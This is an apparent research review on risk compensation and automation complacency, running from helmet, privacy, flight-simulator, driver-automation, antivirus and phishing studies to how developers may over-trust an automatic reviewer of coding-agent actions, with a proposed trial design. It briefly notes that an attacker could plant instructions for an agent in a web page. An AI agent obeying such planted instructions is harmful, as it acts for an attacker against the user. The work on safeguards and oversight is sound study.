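Gamble and Walker came close to making people believe in useless protection, though they never told anyone that the helmet protected them. Their 80 participants wore either a helmet or a cap while pressing a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned pretend money, which they lost if the balloon burst. On balloons that survived, the helmet group averaged 40.4 presses and the cap group averaged 31.1. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about the desire for excitement. Gamble and Walker proposed that the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind and that this made people bolder in general.

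Radun and Lajunen (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, objected that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and spent time adjusting each participant's headgear, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. The article on the study did not specify where the participants came from, and if they were students at the experimenters' university, some may have known of its well-publicised helmet research. Radun and Lajunen also found it odd that the helmet seemed to affect scores on the questionnaire, which is meant to measure a lasting personality trait, more than behaviour in the game.

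An attempt to replicate the result only partly succeeded. Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tested 40 people, half of them in helmets, while recording their brain activity. In each round, participants chose between an even chance of 11 cents or nothing and a safer gamble with the same average payout. The helmet group did not take more risk overall and scored about the same as the other group on the excitement questionnaire. But helmet wearers picked the risky gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was. When the alternative was safest, a sure 5 or 6 cents, they took the risk in 49% of rounds, compared with 26% for people without helmets.

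That pattern differs from the original finding, and it came from a small sample playing a different game. The helmet wearers also reported feeling no more secure than the others, so even if the helmet changed their choices, the experiment provides no evidence that a feeling of safety was the reason. Data from real accidents are more reassuring. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of the research, reports that Olivier and Creighton's estimate of helmets' benefit barely changed when they adjusted it for possible risk compensation.

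A designer should therefore not assume that a shield icon will make people reckless. Gamble and Walker mention another experiment, by Fyhri and Phillips, whose findings may be more useful. Cyclists who normally wore helmets rode downhill more slowly without one, while those who didn't normally wear them rode no faster with one on. People may respond more to losing familiar protection than to gaining new protection, so a trial that switches off an existing safeguard could give a different result from one that introduces it.

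### Control over personal information

The clearest evidence that a reassuring description can change behaviour comes from research on privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) invited students to fill in a survey for a new campus networking site. Students could skip any of the 40 questions, some of which were intrusive. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish a profile containing their answers, and told another 65 that it would publish only half the profiles, picked at random.

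The second arrangement was safer because it halved the chance that anyone would see the answers, but it gave students less control over what happened to those answers. Students who were certain their answers would be published answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, while those who faced the random draw answered 61.5%.

The gap between the groups seems to reflect concern about privacy rather than a lack of effort. The students facing the draw had less reason to fill in a profile that might never appear, but they wrote about as much as the others in answer to open-ended questions, and the gap was widest for the intrusive questions.

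A further two-by-two experiment with 200 students varied whether their answers were certain to be published or published at random, and whether the audience was students alone or students and faculty. When publication was random, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could read the answers, but the audience made less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues argued that people focus on whether they control the release of information and neglect what others may do with it afterwards.

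This experiment varied control, which is not quite the same as protection, but agent products give users plenty of control. A developer may choose which folders her agent can read and which commands it can run. If the argument is right, a detailed settings page could make her more willing to grant access and less attentive to what the agent might do with it. She may feel safer about everything in the folders the more carefully she chooses them.

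### When belief matters more than protection

These studies don't support a general rule that feeling protected changes behaviour more than being protected does. Belief had little or no measurable effect in the studies of the pills and the sunscreen label, but a large effect in the privacy experiments. In *Sunscreen use and duration of sun exposure*, people responded to protection whose strength they did not know.

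One likely reason for the difference is that the students had never used the networking site and had only its description to go on, while the sunbathers could feel whether they were burning. A new user of an agent is in the students' position. After a few months she also has her own experience, and a reviewer that works will have prevented some of the accidents that would have taught her to be careful. Her belief that she is protected should therefore affect her caution more at first, and the effect of actual protection should gradually add to it.

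The stakes differed too. In the experiments that found an effect of belief, people made quick choices with small consequences, such as answering an embarrassing question or pumping up a balloon. The pill trials followed people for months while their own health was at risk. Clicking "don't ask again" resembles the quick choices because it takes a second and any harm seems remote. Connecting an agent to a production database usually takes more thought and often a colleague's agreement. A safeguard's label is more likely to change the first kind of decision than the second, although the second can do far more damage.

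### A trial for an agent product

A company could measure how believing they are protected affects its own developers, without leaving any of them unprotected. An automatic reviewer would be on for everyone. Half the developers would read "An automatic reviewer checks this agent's actions before they run", and the other half would read "No automatic reviewer checks this agent's actions". Both messages would appear in the same place and at the same times, and neither group would see routine approval prompts. If the first group grants wider permissions, belief is the likely cause.

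Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, because colleagues talk to each other and share settings. PROUD similarly put regular sexual partners in the same group to discourage them from sharing pills. The staff who train and support the developers should not know which message each team received, to avoid the weakness Radun and Lajunen found in the helmet experiment.

Although blocks are rare, a developer who has read that there is no reviewer would probably see a block over several weeks. The company could make blocks look like ordinary command failures, but some developers would still guess that a reviewer was running. It should therefore ask everyone, after a few weeks and again at the end, whether they think a reviewer is running and how many dangerous actions they would expect it to stop. Without those answers, a finding of no difference might only mean that nobody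 believed the message.

The company would record each new allow rule and how much it covers, along with every folder, network address and password that a developer lets the agent use. It would also record spending limits and any attempt to switch to bypass mode. Settings show only part of how developers respond, so the company should also record how many jobs each developer delegates, how long the jobs run, and how many involve irreversible actions. It should measure time spent checking the results separately, because that relates to complacency rather than permissions.

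Four weeks of records from before the trial would show whether the groups already differed, as the iPrEx participants did. The trial should probably last at least three months, because a shorter one would mostly capture first reactions to the message and miss any confidence that builds up over uneventful sessions.

The hardest condition to justify ethically is the one in which developers believe a reviewer is active when it is not. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that the balanced placebo design deceives participants in two of its four groups, but the two deceptions are not equally serious. A developer who wrongly thinks she has no reviewer may waste time on extra checks, while one who wrongly thinks she has a reviewer may let an agent delete the data of a customer who never agreed to take part. The sunscreen researchers refused to label a weak cream as strong even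 though only the participants would have been in danger, so a company has even less excuse for telling developers that an inactive reviewer is protecting live systems.

It could still study that group in a simulation, with copied code, invented customer records and passwords that don't open any real system. Participants would agree beforehand that some of what they hear may be untrue, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. Including both of the groups that have no reviewer in the simulation would complete the two-by-two design. The simulation would be less realistic, because people who suspect that the data are fake may take risks they would never take at work. It would also need about four times as many people to estimate how much a working reviewer changes the effect of belief as precisely as it estimates the average effect of belief.

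A company that doesn't want to deceive developers can vary how prominently it tells them about their protection. Every developer would have a working reviewer and see an accurate notice about it once. Half would also see a permanent label and regular counts of blocked actions. This would test a smaller difference in perceived protection, so it might miss a modest effect, but the company could run it on real work.

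## Predicting how supervision weakens: studies of automation complacency

Automation complacency can offset part of a safeguard's benefit even if a developer doesn't change her agent's permissions. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years in pilots, plant operators and drivers, who all supervise machines that usually work.

### The job that automation leaves to people

In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

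Laboratory studies have found that even a highly motivated person can keep her attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Operators won't monitor it well if it has performed acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

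The supervisor also has trouble telling whether a decision is correct. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. At best the supervisor can judge whether they seem acceptable, using knowledge she gained by doing the job herself. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, a newcomer who has always left branch cleanup to an agent may be less likely to notice an odd name in a list of deletions than a programmer who has done the job by hand for years.

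Bainbridge also noted that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem can no longer be controlled, and she recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. When a background safeguard wrongly approves a deletion, the failure is hidden, because the user sees the same thing she would see if the approval were correct.

### An experiment with unreliable automation

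Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people notice when an automatic monitor fails. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes the procedure in more detail, for a version with 24 people. Every ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, each of which pushed the pointer on one of four gauges away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the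 pointer and press a key.

The computer's reliability stayed constant for half the participants. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, and for the rest it caught nine. For the other half of the participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

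In the 1993 experiment, participants using automation with constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, while those using automation with varying reliability detected about four fifths. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. People could therefore see the failures, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

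In the 1992 results, people whose computer missed seven malfunctions in each block did no better at finding them than people whose computer missed two. Within this range, detection depended on whether the automation's reliability stayed constant, not on how high it was. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group's detection improved but never reached the other group's level.

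In both groups the computer caught an average of 11.5 of the 16 malfunctions. By rough arithmetic, people with varying automation would find 3.6 of the remaining 4.5, for a total of about 15, while people with constant automation would find 1.5, for a total of 13. But a reliable enough computer can make up for the drop in attention it causes. Participants whose computer always caught 14 would also end up with nearly 15, even if they noticed only a third of what it missed.

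### Reliability, experience and rare failures

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Besides competing tasks, they identified high and steady reliability as a condition for complacency. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also discussed a related problem, automation bias, in which people fail to act because an aid gave no warning or do the wrong thing because they followed its advice. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals, so a company can't assume that a second colleague will check more carefully than the first.

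People detect a smaller share of failures as a system improves, partly because each check is less likely to find anything. Suppose an agent with a safeguard deletes a needed branch in one of every 250 clean-ups. A programmer who carefully checks 50 clean-ups has about an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. She will probably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and her experience would have been much the same if the safeguard were ten times better.

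The failures that remain may also be harder to see. If a reviewer stops every obviously destructive command, the harmful deletions it allows will be ones that seemed reasonable, and they may seem reasonable to the user too. Bainbridge similarly argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job makes the difficult parts harder.

### When checking less is the right decision

Critics of the concept of complacency object that it blames people for a sensible choice. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that someone who seldom checks a very reliable system may be dividing her attention as well as possible. She will miss some failures, as would anyone with other work to do. To call her complacent, a researcher has to say how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they added that so-called complacent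 behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

The branch example shows how to set such a standard. Suppose reading the list of deleted branches takes two minutes and reveals 80% of the wrong deletions. If nobody notices a wrong deletion until later, the team spends five extra hours recreating the work. The average time that one check saves is then the chance of a wrong deletion, times 80%, times five hours.

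| Situation | Clean-ups that delete a needed branch | Extra cost if found late | Average loss prevented by a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 in 50 | 5 hours | 4.8 minutes |
| Safeguard stops 80% of wrong deletions | 1 in 250 | 5 hours | 1 minute |
| Safeguard stops only 50% | 1 in 100 | 5 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Safeguard stops 80%, but the branches hold a customer's only copy of some work | 1 in 250 | 100 hours | 19 minutes |

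The two-minute check is worth making when there is no safeguard, but it takes more time than it saves once a safeguard stops 80% of mistakes. A programmer who then drops the check is not complacent unless she also drops it when the branches hold a customer's only copy.

The right choice also depends on the safeguard's real catch rate, which she probably doesn't know. If it stops only half of the wrong deletions, she should keep checking, but an ordinary month of work would look almost the same to her whether it stopped half of them or nearly all. If she stopped checking, her mistake would be a reasonable inference from poor information, which supports Moray and Inagaki's complaint about design.

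The calculation also depends on whose time is counted. If a colleague does most of the work of recreating a branch and the programmer loses only an hour, a check saves her about one minute on average, even without a safeguard. She therefore has little personal reason to check, although the company would want her to. If she fails to check after the safeguard is introduced, the reason may be this weak incentive, which existed before the safeguard.

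Checking too much can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the critics' standard to data from a multi-task flight simulation. The model calculated how often people should have looked at the automated task, and the best schedule there was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People whose automation had constant, high reliability looked at it less efficiently than they should have, but their efficiency improved over time, which doesn't fit the idea that growing trust had made them careless. The result casts doubt on the usual explanation for the best-known experiments, but it doesn't rule out complacency in general.

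### Drivers using partial automation

Partially automated cars offer evidence from everyday driving. They steer within a lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 people a Volvo with this kind of automation, called Pilot Assist, for four weeks and filmed them. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) divides the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on activities such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

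| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (after the first update) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (after both updates) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first more attentive with the automation than without it, but by the second half of the month they were less attentive with it. This would be expected if uneventful trips gradually lead people to stop watching. Group C was distracted from the beginning. Its drivers spent more time on motorways and had newer software, and the researchers had emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist when introducing it to them, but had told the other groups more about its limits. Any of these differences could explain Group C's early distraction.

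The evidence behind these figures is limited. In the last two weeks, group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant. Drivers also chose when to turn the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or pick up a phone, in which case some of the distraction would have happened without the system.

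IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a second study, which followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot for a month. If the car sensed no hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, followed by louder alarms and eventually a lockout for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%.

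The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. But they looked away from the road more often around the reminders than they had before, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner once the alert stopped. Similarly, if a company required people to click to confirm "I have reviewed the agent's changes", they might click almost every time but review very little.

These studies measured attention rather than crashes. Using crash and insurance records, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents collisions. By contrast, Reagan and colleagues report that cars with crash-avoidance systems, which warn the driver or brake in an emergency, have repeatedly been found to have fewer crashes than cars without them. A coding agent resembles partial automation because it takes over the routine work, and a background safeguard resembles automatic emergency braking. Products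 such as auto mode combine the two, so the good safety record of crash-avoidance systems doesn't guarantee that the combined product will have a good record too.

The evidence is also becoming dated. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that most research covered the earliest systems and, in some cases, drivers who were new to them. It announces a study that will observe more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. The study will also examine whether people turn the automation on when they already plan to do something else.

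### The Uber test car

The best-documented death involving such a lapse occurred in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road.

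The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator looked up about a second before impact. Uber disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not.

The Board also criticised Uber, listing its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency among the contributing causes. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it could have used to check whether they were paying attention. The crash shows why an employer should not count a person as a layer of protection merely because her job is to watch, though a single crash can't show how often operators stopped watching.

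### People checking AI advice

Recent experiments have begun to test for the same tendencies in people using language models. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors who received the ordinary recommendations scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered ones scored about 73%.

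Despite their training, the doctors could evidently still be misled by bad advice. But the trial had no group working without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. The session was also short, and half of one group's recommendations were wrong, whereas complacency is supposed to grow while a system keeps being right.

The doctors had a recommendation in front of them that they could reject. The paid testers in Anthropic's study also saw each dangerous command before deciding whether to approve it, though they refused fewer as the session went on. A user with a background safeguard has no such cue and must decide on her own to check.

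### Noticing what a silent safeguard missed

Some of the older findings should carry over to this task. Developers run agents while doing other work, and a safeguard that denies a handful of actions in 10,000 will seem steady. The "auto mode on" label resembles the green light in the flight simulation, which stayed on when the computer had failed. The label indicates that the safeguard is running, but users may think it means all is well. They will therefore probably check less over the first weeks, and experience with agents probably won't prevent this.

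The detection rates should not carry over to AI agents. Participants in the simulation had between two and seven failures to find every ten minutes, each visible on a dial for ten seconds. An agent's serious failures are much rarer, and the user may not be at her desk when they happen, but a deleted branch stays in the records for longer than ten seconds. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to continuous watching, so it is little guide to whether someone can read a list of deletions properly at the end of the day. The more likely problem is that she never opens the list.

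There are still good reasons to want the programmer to open it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that designers wrongly treat variation in how people work as a defect to control, even though few of their solutions would work without it. The programmer may remember that a colleague on holiday needs an old branch, which no reviewer could learn from the project's files. Asking her to check a few deletions for reasons like this makes better use of her knowledge than asking her to watch everything.

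The employer can't use the safeguard's blocks, however many there are, to estimate how much it misses. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* recommends regularly sampling the cases that the system cleared and having people who don't handle the alerts review them as if the system had not assessed them. Users could estimate the failure rate from this sample and use it to decide how much checking is worthwhile. If serious misses are as rare as one in 250, though, the sample has to be large.

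A designer can at least calculate the most damage that complacency could do. Suppose agents attempt 100 bad deletions in a year, and the user catches 60 in time to restore the branches, so the team loses 40. A safeguard then stops 80 of the 100. If she checked the remaining 20 as well as before, she would catch 12 and the team would lose eight, a reduction of 80%. If she now catches only four, the team loses 16, a reduction of 60%, and f is −0.25. Even if she stops checking altogether, the team loses 20, half as many as before the safeguard.

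This assumes that the agents attempt no more bad deletions than before, so it excludes the effect of any extra work or access that people give them. Under that assumption, complacency can make the outcome worse only if the user used to catch a larger share of the bad deletions than the safeguard now stops. That could happen to a careful programmer who switches to a weak reviewer and trusts it completely.

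## Learning from antivirus software, filters and other security tools

Antivirus software is the closest older equivalent of a background safeguard for AI agents. It checks files and web addresses while a person works and usually interrupts only when it finds something suspicious. Someone who feels protected might download programs from sites she doesn't trust, open attachments from strangers or put off security updates. Each of these gives attackers more opportunities, much as wider permissions give an agent more ways to do damage.

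Most studies of this response compare people who chose antivirus software with people who didn't. Careless people may have been keener to get it, and some people may have installed it because their computers had already been infected.

### Antivirus users report more incidents

Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people to test a revised version of Wilde's risk homeostasis theory. In this version, a new security product can make people less safe at first and has little or no effect in the long run. The survey gave some support to four predictions:

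- People who used commercial antivirus software were more likely than others to report a security incident in the past year.
- Among people without it, those who saw risky email habits as more dangerous were somewhat less likely to report an incident. Among people with it, that awareness made no such difference.
- The antivirus users' disadvantage shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use.
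- After five years of use, the contrast in the second result had disappeared.

The second result suggests compensation more than the others do. Antivirus users may know that a strange attachment is dangerous but open it anyway because they expect the software to deal with it. However, the software may already stop most of the attacks that a careful person would avoid, leaving mainly those that caution doesn't prevent.

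The first result could come from reverse causation, or from the software alerting people to attacks they would otherwise have missed. Suppose two groups behave identically and each faces 100 attacks. In the group without antivirus software, all 100 succeed but people notice only 30. In the other group, the software blocks 80 and displays a message each time, and people later report 50 of these to a researcher. The protected group reports more incidents, although only 20 of the attacks on it succeeded. A company that moves from bypass mode to an automatic reviewer could see a similar rise in reported incidents, because the reviewer records the actions it denies, while earlier mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

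Jardine corrected statistically for reverse causation and the effects of information, and the link between antivirus use and incidents remained. These corrections are only as good as the data on why people bought the product. Someone who bought it after a bad year may have had riskier habits all along. The improvement over time is also ambiguous, because people who kept having trouble may have stopped using the product, leaving luckier or more careful people as its long-term users.

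The comparison group has changed too, because many people who don't buy antivirus software now have some built into their operating system. According to IT-Online, a 2026 survey of 1,005 US adults by the news site Cybernews found that 53% of PC users relied mainly on this built-in protection. Those who pay for more may therefore be unusual in their habits or worries.

### Who chooses to be protected

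In *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, Pearman, Kumar and colleagues (2016) drew on data from a project that had monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year. They also surveyed 114 of the project's participants and 135 people recruited online.

People with antivirus software were significantly more likely to have had a virus in the past (p = 0.001), but the data don't show whether they had it before or after installing the software. They were not significantly more likely to have turned off system updates (from the monitoring) or to delay or decline software updates (from the survey), though the samples were too small to reliably detect a modest difference.

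One participant wanted protection because their online work required visiting "many different websites that I do not 100% trust". Another liked "to poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up the results. Pearman and colleagues took these remarks to imply risk compensation, but the participants may have chosen protection because they already took risks online. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the participants would do without the software. If the second participant would stop poking around without it, the software enables the risk; otherwise it only reduces the harm.

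People who take more risks do not always choose more protection. Telang (2018), in *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?*, found that visitors to piracy sites were less likely than other people to install antivirus software. The paper estimated that doubling the time someone spent on these sites led to 20% more malware on their computer.

When people choose whether to use protection, this choice can bias comparisons between users and non-users in either direction. If risky people choose protection, it will seem to cause risk-taking, and if cautious people choose it, their caution can hide the extra risks they take because they are protected.

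Antivirus software looks better in data collected from computers than in data from questionnaires. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of home internet traffic by Maier and colleagues, in which people who kept their antivirus software and operating system up to date behaved about as riskily online as those who didn't. Risky behaviour, such as visiting blacklisted addresses, could more than double the chance of a security problem. The paper also cites a 2009 report by the company SurfRight, whose scanner checked the machines of 107,435 users and found infections on 32% of protected machines and 46% of unprotected ones.

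SurfRight's figures suggest the opposite of Jardine's, perhaps because a scanner counts infections that people never notice. They aren't conclusive, because people often run a scanner when they already suspect an infection, and protected and unprotected users may have differed in other ways.

### Giving everyone the same antivirus software

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues removed choice by giving everyone the same antivirus product. They modelled their study on clinical trials and ran it in Montreal from November 2011 to February 2012, with partial funding from the antivirus company Trend Micro. Fifty people bought identical laptops at a reduced price, so that they would treat the machines as their own, and used them at home. Each laptop ran Trend Micro's software, and participants agreed not to install another antivirus product. The researchers logged how people used the laptops and examined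 each machine monthly with separate diagnostic tools.

The antivirus software detected 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops, affecting 38% of users. The monthly examinations and users' reports revealed 20 more possible infections, on ten laptops. Twelve of these were unwanted programs rather than malware, seven were advertising software, and one was a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. Users had unknowingly installed the unwanted programs and advertising software.

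Only the fake antivirus program was discovered because a user reported it. The other 19 might have gone unnoticed without the diagnostic tools, and the antivirus software still didn't recognise them months later.

People who considered themselves computer experts, used the network heavily or shared files directly with other users encountered more malware. In *First clinical study of computer security* (2013), a news release about the study's early results, project leader José Fernandez asked whether experts were at higher risk "because of a false sense of security" or because they were curious and more tolerant of risk. The study could not settle this question because every participant had antivirus software, so the researchers could not compare how experts behaved without it.

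Heavy use may explain part of the pattern, since an expert who installs twice as many programs as her neighbour will encounter more malware even if she is equally careful with each one. A larger study cited by Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, based on records from the security company Symantec, found that software developers faced more attempted malware attacks than gamers, other professionals or the remaining users. The people most likely to use coding agents therefore have high exposure, and their technical skill is a poor reason to assume they will be cautious.

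### Why compensation is hard to confirm in security

In *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) concluded that no experiment that was both realistic and ethical could isolate any increase in risk-taking caused by protecting computer users. In a realistic test, people would endanger their own files and accounts. Lending them a computer avoids that harm but changes their behaviour. In an experiment by Egelman and Schechter, for example, participants disregarded warnings because the laptop belonged to the researchers.

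Even when behaviour changes, the reason may be unclear. Renaud and Warkentin discuss a survey of 176 people by Zhang and colleagues, in which those who thought they had strong technical protection were less inclined to follow security policies. But the link seemed to depend on how much control people felt they had. This resembles the privacy experiments, where students disclosed more when they controlled publication. Surveys like this also measure intentions rather than behaviour, and people may give the answer they think is responsible.

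Studies that compare protected people with unprotected people can miss changes in behavior that appear when the same person gains protection. In an experiment by Streff and Geller, people who first drove without a seat belt drove faster once they put one on, but a comparison of separate belted and unbelted groups found no difference. Most antivirus studies compare separate groups, so they could miss a change in someone's behavior when they first install the software.

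Using Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, Renaud and Warkentin suggest that antivirus software may be too invisible to make its users less careful. If so, evidence from antivirus software may understate how much less careful people become with an agent safeguard, because they notice at once that the approval prompts are gone.

Renaud and Warkentin's pessimistic conclusion is mainly about Wilde's theory and its target level of risk, but a company only needs to know whether feeling protected leads developers to grant wider permissions. They suggest making people believe that a risk is higher than it is. One version of the two-by-two design does this, because half the developers are told that their working reviewer is off.

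Taking more risk is sometimes worthwhile. In a study by Ruoti and colleagues, also described by Renaud and Warkentin, people were more willing to use credit cards online because they knew the bank would refund fraudulent charges. Similarly, when a developer lets an agent attempt a useful job she would otherwise have abandoned, the benefit may outweigh the added risk.

### When a filter makes attacks rare

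Email filters may make people more likely to miss the phishing emails that get through, even if the filters don't make them feel safe. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. A filter that removes most of them makes the remaining ones rarer, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* measured this effect in a search task unrelated to email. Participants' score for finding the target, corrected for false alarms, was 58% when half the displays contained one and 40% when only a tenth did.

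Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the same idea with simulated office email. Participants handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that the participants were about 30 undergraduates who had received brief training and knew that the study concerned phishing, but not how common the attacks would be.

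Sawyer and Hancock called this a "prevalence paradox", because better automation leaves people less able to catch what it misses. They also considered that an attacker could exploit the effect deliberately, by keeping attacks rare so that the human target stops expecting them. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent in a web page could benefit in the same way when the user has seen hundreds of uneventful sessions.

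The evidence that people miss more phishing emails when attacks are rare is weaker than the effect's name suggests. At a rate of 1%, each set of 300 messages contains only three attacks, so the estimate rests on few chances to catch one. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) also found that rarity could make people less able to distinguish phishing from legitimate email, but its participants did little better than chance overall, which left little room for rarity to make them worse. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) used real emails and a larger set of messages, and found no significant difference in miss rates between groups that saw phishing at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%.

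A filter can still help even when the effect is strong. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails, including 200 attacks, and staff fall for a quarter of the attacks, or 50. A filter removes 192 of the attacks, so about 1% of the remaining emails are dangerous. If staff now fall for half of the remaining eight attacks, four succeed. Two would have succeeded if staff had stayed as alert as before, so f is about −0.04.

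By making mistakes rarer, an agent safeguard may also make them harder to spot in a list of completed actions. The effect may differ for the prompts that still reach the user, because the reviewer removes safe requests as well as dangerous ones. In the Codex breakdown from Trębacz and colleagues, only three of the 720 reviewed requests led the agent to stop and ask the user. If the reviewer's denials were broadly correct, most of those three deserved attention, whereas a person answering all 720 would have seen few dangerous requests.

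Practice might also help with the rare cases. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* that people who saw phishing emails more often during training became more sensitive to them. A company could have developers practise on lists of agent actions that contain more mistakes than usual, though the skill may not last through months of uneventful work.

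### A training page that made people feel safe

A visible sign of protection can also backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month experiment with 14,773 employees of a large company. The company sent them simulated phishing emails during their normal work. When employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake site, half of them saw a web page that explained the exercise and taught them about phishing. The other half didn't.

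Employees in the training group clicked on 3,593 phishing emails, compared with 3,087 in the other group, and took 27% more dangerous actions (2,730, against 2,155). Reading the training page was voluntary, so the result doesn't apply to mandatory training.

Lain and colleagues proposed a false sense of security as a possible explanation. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it "made me feel safe", and 40% agreed that "the company is protecting me from bad emails". But they were asked about these feelings only after the experiment, and their answers don't show that people who felt safer clicked more. Employees may also have learned from the page that the company sent harmless fake phishing emails, and taken later ones less seriously.

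The same experiment tested warnings on the suspicious emails themselves. Employees who saw a warning clicked far less often than those who saw none, and a detailed warning worked no better than a short one. A warning about one email gives the reader a reason to examine it, while a page that appears after a mistake may reassure her that someone else is dealing with the problem. A notice from an agent safeguard could have either effect. A developer who reads "Blocked: this would delete branches on the team's server" learns what went wrong and has something specific to check, which she wouldn't get from a label that only mentions protection.

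### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the main studies by how well they separate risk compensation from the tendency of riskier people to choose protection.

| Rank | Study | Who decided what people received | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lain and colleagues | The experiment | Whether feeling safe caused the extra clicks |
| 2 | Sawyer and Hancock | The experiment | Whether people take more risks, since the study measured only how well they handled attacks |
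| 3 | Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues | The researchers, who gave everyone the same product | How the same people would behave without it |
| 4 | Jardine | The users, with statistical corrections for some other explanations | Whether the corrections were sufficient, and whether reports match real incidents |
| 5 | Telang | The users | Whether installing antivirus software changes anyone's behaviour |
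| 6 | Pearman and colleagues | The users | Whether the viruses, the risky browsing or the software came first |

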